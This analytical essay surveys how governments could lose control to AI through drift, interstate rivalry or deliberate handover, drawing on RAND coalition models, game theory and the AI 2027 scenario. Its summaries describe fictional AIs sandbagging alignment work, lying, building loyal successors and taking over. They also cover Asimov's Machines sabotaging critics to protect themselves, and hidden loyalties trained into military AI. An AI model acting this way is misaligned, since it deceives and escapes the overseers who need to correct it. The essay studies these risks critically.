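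Pensioners also don't fit the theory well. They rarely serve in the army and mostly pay less tax than they did when they worked, yet elected governments often treat them generously because they vote. Supporters of the drift view could answer that pensioners live in states that still need everybody else, and that even oil states have needed human soldiers and clerks. Nobody has seen a state that needs no one, so the evidence can't settle whether votes would still protect people in one. It does suggest that a country with strong elections would drift more slowly than one without them.

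### When one safeguard leans on another

Kulveit and colleagues think that when people lose influence in one place, using what they have left elsewhere often moves the problem instead of solving it. For example, if workers lose their wages, voters can tax the machines and have the government pay everyone an income from AI profits. But people would then depend on the government's payments, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. They would have protected themselves against lost wages by giving the state more power over them, just as its reasons to serve them were weakening.

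The drift would naturally start in the economy. Wages and other pay have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is now about 70% of it, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. If machines do the work, households lose their main source of income, and businesses have less reason to make what households want. Companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did with their own profits for decades.

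Culture affects what people ask of the state. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and spread ideas could keep a harmful ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in public opinion.

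If people expect AI to replace grid analysts, employers may also stop training them, and students may choose other careers, before AI can do the work. A minister who later decides to hire analysts again may find that there aren't any, even if AI turns out to be unable to replace them.

All of this shows that checks between institutions can fail together, not that they will. By the paper's account, the links between economy, culture and state can work for or against human interests, so a state that serves people well could equally use them to correct an economy that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate which effect is stronger. They propose measuring human influence, limiting what AI systems may own or decide, and building AI delegates to speak for people, but they warn that businesses and states will have good reasons to get around any limit that puts them at a serious disadvantage.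 They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Knowledge that nobody replaces

The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a similar loss of knowledge in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that a good decision combines general knowledge, which a community shares, with knowledge of the particular case. People who study their own problems also add to the shared knowledge. An AI agent that gives excellent personal advice removes much of the reason to study, so shared knowledge shrinks even though every user is glad of the advice. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, while very accurate AI makes them worse off. The model also has a tipping point, because shared knowledge takes constant effort to maintain.

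*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models human capability and delegation together and finds a threshold past which dependence becomes irreversible. It assumes that people need practice to keep a skill and some existing capability to learn more. The grid operator illustrates the second assumption. If it still has two analysts, they can train ten more and it will recover in a few years, but if both have retired, it has nobody to do the training.

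Park and colleagues fitted their model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, not to government. A ministry could also write its methods down, or use AI to teach them, which would make the threshold less final. Still, under both models, waiting for visible trouble could be a mistake, because decisions may stay good until the machine fails, and by then the people who could have replaced it are gone.

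### Counting who can settle a decision

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this kind of loss measurable. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Their central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles a decision whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal when it would stop being decisive if any one member left.

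In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three can carry a vote. If four AI members join and always vote together, as copies of the same model might, the committee has nine members and needs five votes. The AI bloc can then win with the support of any one person, while the people can win without the bloc only if all five vote the same way.

| AI members added | Votes needed | People needed if the AI bloc agrees | People needed if it doesn't |
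|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | No bloc | 3 |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 1 | All 5 |
| 5 | 6 of 10 | 1 | They can't win |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | None | They can't win |

With four AI members, people still hold most of the seats, so a citizen who counted seats would see nothing wrong. If the AI members vote as a bloc, a fifth gives them a veto and a sixth lets them decide alone.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. As AI members join the committee, people drop out of the coalitions, but only the third measure shows this. The size of a minimal coalition rises from three to six, which by itself would suggest that power is spreading to more members.

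Moon and Boudreaux call this addition of AI members AI enfranchisement. In the second pathway, human disenfranchisement, people lose their places. If the government eliminates two of the five original seats through automation, two people can form the majority that used to take three. The third pathway is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the people who vote. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes this as the subtlest of the three, since people don't notice the absence of options they were never shown.

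A machine that sets the order of votes can determine the result, even if it hides nothing and ministers cast all the votes. Suppose five ministers must choose between shutting down the north, rationing power everywhere and keeping the grid running. Two prefer shutdown, then rationing, then running. Two prefer rationing, then running, then shutdown. The fifth prefers running, then shutdown, then rationing. In paired votes, shutdown beats rationing by three to two, rationing beats running by four to one, and running beats shutdown by three to two. If the machine puts shutdown against rationing first and the winner against running, the cabinet keeps the grid running. If it starts with rationing against running, the cabinet shuts down the north, and if it starts with running against shutdown, the cabinet rations power.

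Moon and Boudreaux predict an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The six AI members in the last row of the table form such a coalition, but so does a human dictator, or the whole of a committee that acts only unanimously. To tell whether the end state is machine rule, one must also check who is in the coalition.

The mathematics also doesn't show that the end state would be permanent. Boudreaux expects it to be for separate reasons. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems from thousands of procedures would be slow and expensive. These are claims about how machines and institutions behave, and counting coalitions can't confirm them. Measuring how quickly a government is approaching the end state requires repeated counts, which is why Moon and Boudreaux want governments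 to track coalitions over time. They also recommend minimum human participation in areas such as military decisions, and regular checks on whether an organisation could still restore human decision-making.

Looking only at who formally holds the power to decide will miss much of the reliance that exists in practice. Three ministers who always sign what the system recommends are still a decisive coalition on paper. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override the machine, how much time they have and how many tasks one system covers. Time and task coverage are useful measures, but overrides may become rare just because the advice has improved. Auditors could occasionally give ministers a recommendation containing a deliberate error and see whether anyone catches it.

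### Would an honest adviser stop the drift?

Suppose researchers solve alignment, and the cabinet's system tells ministers the truth and tries to help them get what they want. A minister could then ask it whether the government is losing the ability to run the grid without it. If so, the system would confirm this and draft a plan to hire analysts. A government with such an adviser seems unlikely to become more reliant on machines than it wants to be.

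*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a critic who likes much of the paper, makes this case in detail. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and if they do, governments can tax those wages heavily. The few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies could all have truthful assistants to warn them that they were about to lose power. They are few enough to make a deal, and cheating would be less attractive because they would deal with one another repeatedly. The critic concludes that most people might lose their influence but these few would keep theirs, and guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

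Kaczynski had also described that outcome, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else, as the alternative to drift. Most citizens lose power in either case, so for them the disagreement is over who ends up with it.

The critic also thinks the problem can wait. A gradual process gives people time to study it and respond, with far better AI to help them, whereas a coup or a sudden takeover might leave no second chance. This argument is persuasive for the visible parts of drift, such as falling wages, but weaker for lost skills. If the threshold models are even roughly right, the chance to recover those skills could pass while everything still seemed to work.

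The paper's authors have answered in online discussions that critics overrate how much individual leaders control. They say a prime minister or chief executive already serves the institution at least as much as he or she directs it, and one who refuses to serve it tends to lose the job. They also doubt that loyal AI representatives could always solve problems that need many people to act together, but they aren't sure, because it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everybody becomes smarter at once. One author imagines monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city, some of them with devoted human lawyers. The lawyers can see what is coming, but the rest of the city grows richer without them, and eventually the monkeys can't afford the taxes and rent.

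Governments have had honest expert warnings about climate change for decades and have acted on them only in part. The warnings were still worth having, and superhuman advisers might be much better than scientists at working out deals that everyone would accept.

An honest adviser is also of little use to someone who doesn't want to hear from it. To make the drift view as plausible as possible, the critic imagines that people who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it. Most choose AI products that flatter them and play down the danger, and they treat anyone who warns them as an enemy. Companies then have little reason to sell truthful ones. This version needs AI that is slightly misaligned, or that developers have aligned with what customers like to hear. The critic doubts that this halfway state would last, since millions of AI researchers would be working on alignment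 in the meantime.

The critic's argument works best where one government can fix the problem alone. Keeping a few dozen grid analysts costs little, needs no treaty, and requires only that a minister ask the adviser in time and believe its answer. The tax base is harder to protect, because AI companies can move to whichever country taxes them least. Even where the adviser works as the critic hopes, ministers who avoid disempowerment by following its warnings would still be relying on a machine to judge how far they should rely on it.

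## Reliance forced by rivalry between states and firms

An honest adviser could warn the cabinet that it is losing the ability to run the grid without the machine, and the cabinet could believe the warning but still hand over more control because it fears responding too slowly to the state behind the attack. If that state lets a machine direct its malicious software, the software can change its methods every few seconds, and ministers who meet for twenty minutes before each countermeasure will be too slow to prevent a blackout in the north. Supporters of the rivalry view think most political reliance will come about this way, with governments knowingly giving up control because a rival already has, or might.

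Suspicion of a rival is enough to force this kind of reliance, even if the rival doesn't want to race. It doesn't require carelessness, as the drift view does, or a deceptive machine. Some people in Washington already think in terms of a race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a congressional commission that in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities.

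### Ten votes in AI 2027

The best-known story of such a race is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a forecast based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and from then on American officials judge nearly every safety question by how the answer would affect America's lead. By August the president is asking whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks, and OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient. China is behind and wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats don't produce one.

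In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. When they add random noise to it, it gets better at some alignment research, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. The researchers want to go back to an older model, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a leak to the press, the government joins the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which has to vote on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario's two endings diverge from that vote.

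In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop when he is winning. By December, cabinet members, generals and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost all of them do so for hours a day. The few who refuse lose out to competitors who use it. Officials are therefore competing with one another as well as with China, which puts pressure on even those who distrust Agent-5 to use it.

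In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions by mid-2028, and the authorities almost always give it. It persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons and that it can produce countermeasures within months. Despite their discomfort, they take humans out of the loop, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two systems then negotiate a peace that serves neither country, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone.

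In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers isolate copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut the system down. They replace it with a system whose reasoning people can read, but which speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain can accept the slower pace because the president shuts down the projects of five trailing American companies and sells it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, against about 10% for DeepCent. DeepCent suspects that its own system is misaligned too, but it has no comparable lead in computing power, so it settles for a quick fix, which fails.

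American officials come to rely on machines in this ending as well. The president asks an AI system for advice on geopolitics, and at a summit in June 2028 the AIs on both sides steer the negotiations. The researchers can no longer follow the work, and the AIs have written most of the safety case, but the Americans press on because DeepCent is close behind. The endings differ in whether the American system is trustworthy and who controls it. In this one it happens to be trustworthy, and a small committee of executives and officials controls it.

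Agent-5's lies contribute a good deal to the outcome of the race ending, but the arms race also pushes both governments to trust their AIs with more in the slowdown ending, where the American system is honest. Kokotajlo and colleagues evidently think that rivalry is enough to cause this reliance. That is their judgment about how governments behave, and its presence in both endings isn't independent evidence for it.

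AI Futures Project's forecasters have revised their dates several times. When they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They have since focused on the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and that at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

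Political events have followed the scenario less closely. In the scenario, China's leader begins merging the country's AI companies into one national project in mid-2026, and the update concedes that this has apparently not happened. The group's dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The dates therefore don't forecast whether governments will race, which is the part of the scenario the rivalry view most depends on.

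### Firms that keep their managers

Competition between companies could have the same effect on governments, even without an arms race. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagines software that manages staff better than managers do. Companies that use it decide faster and negotiate better deals than those that keep human managers, so nearly all companies automate management, sometimes including the chief executive's job. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. They sell people excellent goods very cheaply, which makes it hard to show a court that they have done harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

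Critch tells three versions of the story. In the second, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in the third, banks automate instead of being bypassed as before. The outcome is the same each time because the pressure to produce is the same, whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away.

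The third version adds governments, which demand more detailed reports from the automated companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen theirs too or lose influence. When citizens finally ask for the production web to be shut down, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Ministers can no longer make this most important decision, even though they never handed a political decision to a machine.

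A sceptic could accept that competition forces companies to automate and produce efficiently, yet doubt that this ends badly. If a company's AI faithfully serves its shareholders, competition doesn't force the company to spend the proceeds on anything they would hate. This seems right about profits but is less convincing about damage that falls on everybody, because a company that protects the drinking water pays the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, however loyal its AI is. Governments exist partly to deal with that problem, so Critch's story depends heavily on their failing to agree on common rules. Critch also mentions policy research which found that competition has raised safety standards in some industries.

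### A game for two states

A simple game shows how two governments could both delegate decisions to machines and both regret it. Each government chooses whether to keep human review of its machine's decisions or delegate them entirely. Points represent everything a government cares about. If both keep review, each gets 3 points. If only one delegates, it gets 4 because its speed gives it an advantage, and the other gets 1. If both delegate, each gets 2, because neither has an advantage and both have lost the pause in which somebody might have noticed a misunderstanding.

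A state that delegates also risks a malfunction. The machine fails with probability p, and the state then loses 10 points, so its average loss from malfunctions is 10p points.

| What the two states do | Points before malfunctions | With p = 15% | With p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state delegates alone | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| The rival delegates alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
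| Both delegate | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A state does better to delegate when p is below 10%, whatever its rival does. If the rival keeps review, the state gets 4 − 10p by delegating and 3 by keeping review. If the rival delegates, it gets 2 − 10p by delegating and 1 by keeping review.

At a 15% risk of failure, then, both states keep human review and get 3 each. If engineers cut the risk to 5%, both states delegate and get 1.5 each, so they end up half as well off with a machine that is three times as safe. More safety work won't get them back to 3, since even a machine that never fails would leave them with 2 each.

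In a related argument, the economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers respond to safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Later studies mostly found that this cancels only part of the benefit. In the game, the added risk-taking more than cancels the benefit, because each state uses the safer machine to gain on the other.

The value most open to dispute is the 2 for mutual delegation. If machines governed so well that two delegating states each got 4 before malfunctions, each would have 3.5 at a 5% risk, and making the machine safer would have helped them both. Supporters of the handover view expect something like this. The trap arises only if the machine is more useful for beating a rival than for governing.

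### Damage to both sides, and a second round

A malfunctioning weapon could easily hurt both countries. Suppose that both states lose 10 points each time either machine fails. The threshold for delegating stays at 10%, because a state's choice affects only the risk from its own machine. At a 5% risk of failure, both still delegate, and they end up with 1 point each instead of 1.5. The threshold would fall to 5% if each state had to compensate the other in full, but it seems unlikely that a government could collect that compensation after a war.

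Because a failure would damage both states, each has an interest in making the other's machine safer. Once a rival has delegated, each percentage point cut from its failure rate is worth a tenth of a point to its neighbour. Before then, sharing safety research might persuade the rival to delegate, so a government that wants to share it has to consider what the rival would do with a safer machine.

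States also meet more than once, so suppose they play repeatedly at a 5% risk, and each keeps human review until the other delegates, then delegates for good. A state that delegates first gains half a point once (3.5 instead of 3) and loses 1.5 points in every later round (1.5 instead of 3). Restraint is worthwhile if the state gives each round at least a quarter of the weight it gives the one before. This condition is fairly easy to meet, which probably explains why rivals cooperate as often as they do. Safer machines make it harder to meet, and with a machine that never fails, the required weight rises to a half.

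Secrecy raises the required weight much further, to about 87% if a state can delegate for ten rounds before the other notices. If delegating alone for one round wins the contest permanently, the threat of later punishment does not deter a state at all. Officials in *AI 2027* fear that they are in this last situation, and wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. A government that believes this has little reason to care about its later reputation.

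### What an inspector can see

If the two states could inspect each other, neither would have to guess what the other was doing. At a 5% risk, inspections would remove the temptation to cheat if they caught a cheating state a quarter of the time, early enough for its rival to respond before losing anything. A state that cheated would get a payoff of 3.5 three times out of four and 1.5 otherwise. That averages 3, which is no more than it gets by keeping its word.

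AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan relies on inspection, and the blog Planned Obsolescence describes it as essentially an arms control deal. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides audit. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. A state that cheated would thus have a good chance of being caught before it gained that advantage.

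However, inspectors can check computing hardware much more easily than they can check whether officials use their own judgment. They can count the processors in a data centre and measure its electricity use, but they can't tell whether the minister who signs each of a machine's recommendations would ever refuse one. A treaty could require a ten-minute delay before any automated strike, and inspectors could test for it, but a government could probably remove the delay with a software update on the first day of a war. Two rivals who want to limit delegation may therefore have to limit how capable their machines are.

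The United States and China would also have to agree on who stays ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan attracts China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The two-state game leaves out this difficulty because its players start level. The difficulty does appear in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where diplomats have a workable set of inspection methods by December 2027 but can't agree to use them because neither government wants to be seen giving in. The machines then negotiate a treaty, which the two sides sign the following summer.

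### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

The size of the lead is central to an earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, each with a given capability and a level of safety it chooses between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI avoids disaster equals its safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

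Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, and the enmity between them is e. The trailing team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is also its probability of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the trailing team values that success at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is better for the trailing team when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without giving the other team a reason to lower its own safety and overtake.

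With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces it to 40%. In the slowdown ending, the president widens OpenBrain's lead by giving it its competitors' computing power. The committee does want to be cautious, but it needs the larger lead to act on that caution. The model also suggests why DeepCent, which has no lead, is less careful than OpenBrain.

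Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about who is ahead. The second finding concerns information about rivals' capabilities, while the delegation game depends on information about their actions, so it is not a direct argument against inspections. But an inspector in a data centre would probably learn about both, and might reassure two rivals about cheating while showing one of them that it was close enough to overtake.

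The Anh Han and colleagues (2020) modelled a race between developers over many rounds and found that the outcome depended heavily on how long the race was expected to last. When developers can reach supremacy soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms everyone. When supremacy is far off, society would do better under some conditions if developers took more risks. A rule that slows every race would therefore sometimes do harm.

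### Is there anything to win?

All these models assume that the less cautious side gains something. In the delegation game that gain, g, is one point, and the whole result depends on it. Delegating is worthwhile only if g is greater than 10p, where p is the probability that the machine fails. Reducing g from 1 to 0.1 therefore lowers the highest acceptable failure rate from 10% to 1%.

There are good reasons to think g is often small. A cabinet can use AI to trace the intrusion, draft the options and estimate the losses, and still make the decision itself. Delegating the decision too would save only the minutes the ministers spend deciding, and would improve the outcome only when they would have chosen worse than the machine. For a budget or a criminal code, a few weeks of debate give a foreign rival no advantage. Removing the ministers could even create a weakness, because an enemy who worked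 out which signals make the system isolate the north could fake them and black out the region without getting into the grid.

Supporters of the rivalry view can reply that governments act on the advantage they fear a rival has, even when the fear is mistaken. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It was actually behind, but the belief still shaped what the United States built. Supporters can add that small gains accumulate, as they do for Critch's companies. A country whose machine-run agencies made its economy grow an extra 2% a year would be about 22% ahead after a decade, and could pay for a larger army. Human review may also become a greater disadvantage, because ten minutes of deliberation matters far more against an opponent who needs one second than against one who also needs ten minutes.

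The first reply is probably true, but it means that evidence could weaken the pressure. If joint tests showed that advised ministers did about as well as an unsupervised machine, both governments would have less to fear from keeping their ministers. The point about accumulation is weaker, because most of that 2% could come from using AI for ordinary administration while people still decide policy. The point about speed seems to me the hardest to answer, though only for decisions where the opponent sets the pace, such as cyber defence and missile interception.

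Rivalry could still make governments rely on machines for laws and budgets, which are written partly in response to threats. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the generals decide to rearm because Agent-5 has told them what China is building. A finance ministry in that situation could take as long as it liked to debate its defence budget, but it could judge the threat only by asking the machine.

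## The case for handing authority to machines that have earned trust

Drift and rivalry both lead governments into a dependence they would rather have avoided, but some people would be glad to see a machine take over from the cabinet on the night of the grid attack. If the machine understood the intrusion better than any minister, gave the northern towns as much weight as the capital, and had no career to protect, a family in the north might well prefer its judgment. Supporters of handing over authority think a whole community could rightly make that choice, and that refusing to do so might lead to deaths.

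### Asimov's four Machines

Isaac Asimov imagined such a world in his 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict". By the 2050s, four giant computers called the Machines run the economies of the world's four Regions, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors that the Machines shouldn't be making. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months behind schedule, and a food plant in Tientsin is laying off workers.

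Byerley investigates and finds that several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects they are disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to ban the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on the minds of robots, tells him that disobedience can't explain the errors. The Machines learn from results, so if a manager kept departing from their advice, they would adjust the next advice to compensate. She concludes that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. Each error does little damage but reduces the influence of someone who opposes them.

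Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Calvin reasons that the Machines have extended this law from individual people to humanity as a whole. She thinks they protect themselves first because humanity would suffer without them, and keep quiet about this because the truth would make people unhappy. Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost any say in its future. Calvin replies that it never had any, because people were always at the mercy of wars and economic forces they didn't understand.

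Susan Calvin's reply has some force, since few finance ministers have ever controlled a recession. But her evidence is weak, because she takes both good and bad results as signs that the Machines are benevolent. A hostile Machine that wanted to remove its critics would have produced the same steel figures. The Machines also began deciding who was a danger to humanity without the consent of the people of Asimov's world, who had only given them the job of planning production.

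### Serving people or replacing them

Scott Alexander made the modern case in an October 2026 essay, *Against Against Handover*. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the essay distinguishes support for handover from successionism, which critics tend to confuse with it. Successionists think AI systems should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at human expense. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes one of them, the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who describes humans as "an intermediary step". Supporters of handover put human interests first, and think that giving control to aligned AI systems may be the best way to serve them. If a machine cut off the whole country's electricity to keep its own data centres running, a successionist might not mind, but a supporter of handover would call it a disaster.

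Alexander thinks handing authority to machines sounds worse than it is because many people see the state as the highest expression of a nation's life, and so believe its leader must be one of their own. He prefers a liberal view of the state as a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, cities would use them, and he sees no reason to treat lawmakers differently, since a president is also supposed to be a public servant.

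The comparison leaves out a state's unusual powers. A town that dislikes its rubbish company can hire another, whereas a government can imprison people who complain and has a large say in the rules for replacing it.

Nobody knows how many people agree with Alexander. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of the view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is Teslo's impression after only three weeks of living in San Francisco. In a personal essay, *The Silent Consensus* (OpenAI, 2026), Dean Ball writes that people in the industry mostly whisper their expectation that human primacy will end, or leave it unsaid. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects handover outright in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). Williams argues in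 *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' remarks suggest otherwise.

### A leader who needs nobody

Alexander's weakest proposal responds to a danger analysed in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Supporters of the drift view point out that even dictators need people who will obey them. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

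Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs the consent of the people in those jobs and could replace them with systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army buys, and those systems might pass it on to the successors they help build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or design weapons. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to gradually neglect their citizens as people lose this leverage, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a few people could exploit the loss very quickly.

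A smaller conspiracy is also easier to hide. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of giving the plot away, independently of the others. If the coup needs 200 officers, the chance that all of them keep the secret is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2%. If it needs five people and an automated army, the chance is about 90%.

Alexander considers several ways of arranging command over such an army and rejects them. If it obeys the president, the president can seize power at any time. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve its orders, they can seize power together. He imagines an army that acts only when 51% of voters approve each order with private digital keys, but he doubts that anyone will build one. He therefore proposes machine soldiers that believe in democracy. This would preserve the present safeguard, ordinary soldiers' belief in democracy, in a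 new form. But it would also make machines the final guarantee of the constitution, so he counts it as a form of handover.

He calls the proposal Kemalist AI, after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army came to see itself as the guardian of his secular republic. That history isn't reassuring, because Turkish officers overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and the regime that followed the 1960 coup hanged the deposed prime minister, Adnan Menderes. Soldiers who put a constitution above elected leaders have to judge for themselves when the leaders have betrayed it. Machine soldiers should obviously refuse to black out the north because it votes for the opposition. It's less clear what they should do if the cabinet cites the intrusion and they suspect that the real reason is the vote.

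### The same fear, with people still in charge

Someone can accept everything in *AI-Enabled Coups* and still want tighter human control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend there that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent overseers access to the strongest capabilities. The machines would refuse much as Alexander's soldiers did, but people would still check the machines and one another.

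Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, also regards concentrated power as the greatest risk, and concludes that AI should be spread widely. Competing companies and freely downloadable models would keep any one group from getting too far ahead, and people could use each developer's systems to check the others'. Naam would reconsider if a single model could pose a material risk of extinction by itself. Naam's answer is less convincing on Alexander's worry about armies, which have to take orders from someone even if every household owns an equally good AI.

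Alexander is right that three officials can collude, but it doesn't follow that a hundred can. Suppose the automated army obeyed only orders signed by 100 people from rival parties and independent courts. The five-person plot would then need 95 more members, and on the same assumptions its chance of staying secret would fall from 90% to 13%. Collecting 100 signatures would take far too long during a missile attack, but an order to send troops into the capital can usually wait a day.

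Alexander also argues that defenders of freedom have to defeat every would-be dictator, since one success is enough. A democracy with a steady 1% annual risk of a coup has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every year, the chance of never having a coup is about 90%. Human safeguards that keep improving could therefore be enough. Alexander's point also applies to machine guardians, which would have to stay loyal through every update and every attempt to retrain them.

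Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander about the alternatives to handover but draws a different conclusion. He thinks every known alternative involves something worse or would soon collapse, and that the way to avoid this choice is to not build superintelligence at all. If that is still possible, much of the case for handover is less urgent, because it mostly concerns what to do once such machines exist.

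### From an AI president to a machine that arranges the world

Soldiers who protect elections don't make the winners any better at governing or more honest. Alexander worries about candidates who use AI propaganda to frighten voters into electing them, and then give most of the future's wealth to their friends. His next proposal, President Claude, would need a constitutional amendment allowing an AI to run for president. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states would have to agree, so it is unlikely to happen without a deliberate decision.

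In Alexander's example, voters in 2028 choose among JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Claude 10, an imaginary future version of Anthropic's model. Claude 10 is cleverer than the others and cannot lie. It wants nothing for itself, consults people who know better, and thinks carefully about when to follow its conscience and when to defer to the public. Its policies are also closer to the reader's own than any rival's. Alexander asks whether the reader would vote for it.

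Parliament of Angels, the third proposal, deals with lawmaking. Elected representatives can be corrupt or out of touch, but citizens who vote on laws directly seldom have time to study them. Alexander complains that interest groups in California keep trying to hide subsidies for themselves in ballot measures with attractive titles. He suggests giving each citizen a personal AI representative. A citizen could train it by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite commentator and listing a few disagreements. The representative would vote as the citizen would if they were smarter and better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate with everyone else's representatives. The citizen could still override it and vote directly.

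The negotiation is the most promising part. Suppose a rule that allows the cabinet to shut down the north would cost each of four million northerners $500 and save each of 20 million other people $200. In a simple vote, the 20 million would win and the northerners would lose their money. Personal representatives could instead agree that everyone outside the north pays $120 into a compensation fund, which gives each northerner $600. Each northerner would then gain $100, and everyone else would gain $80. Citizens rarely strike bargains like this themselves because it would take them far too long.

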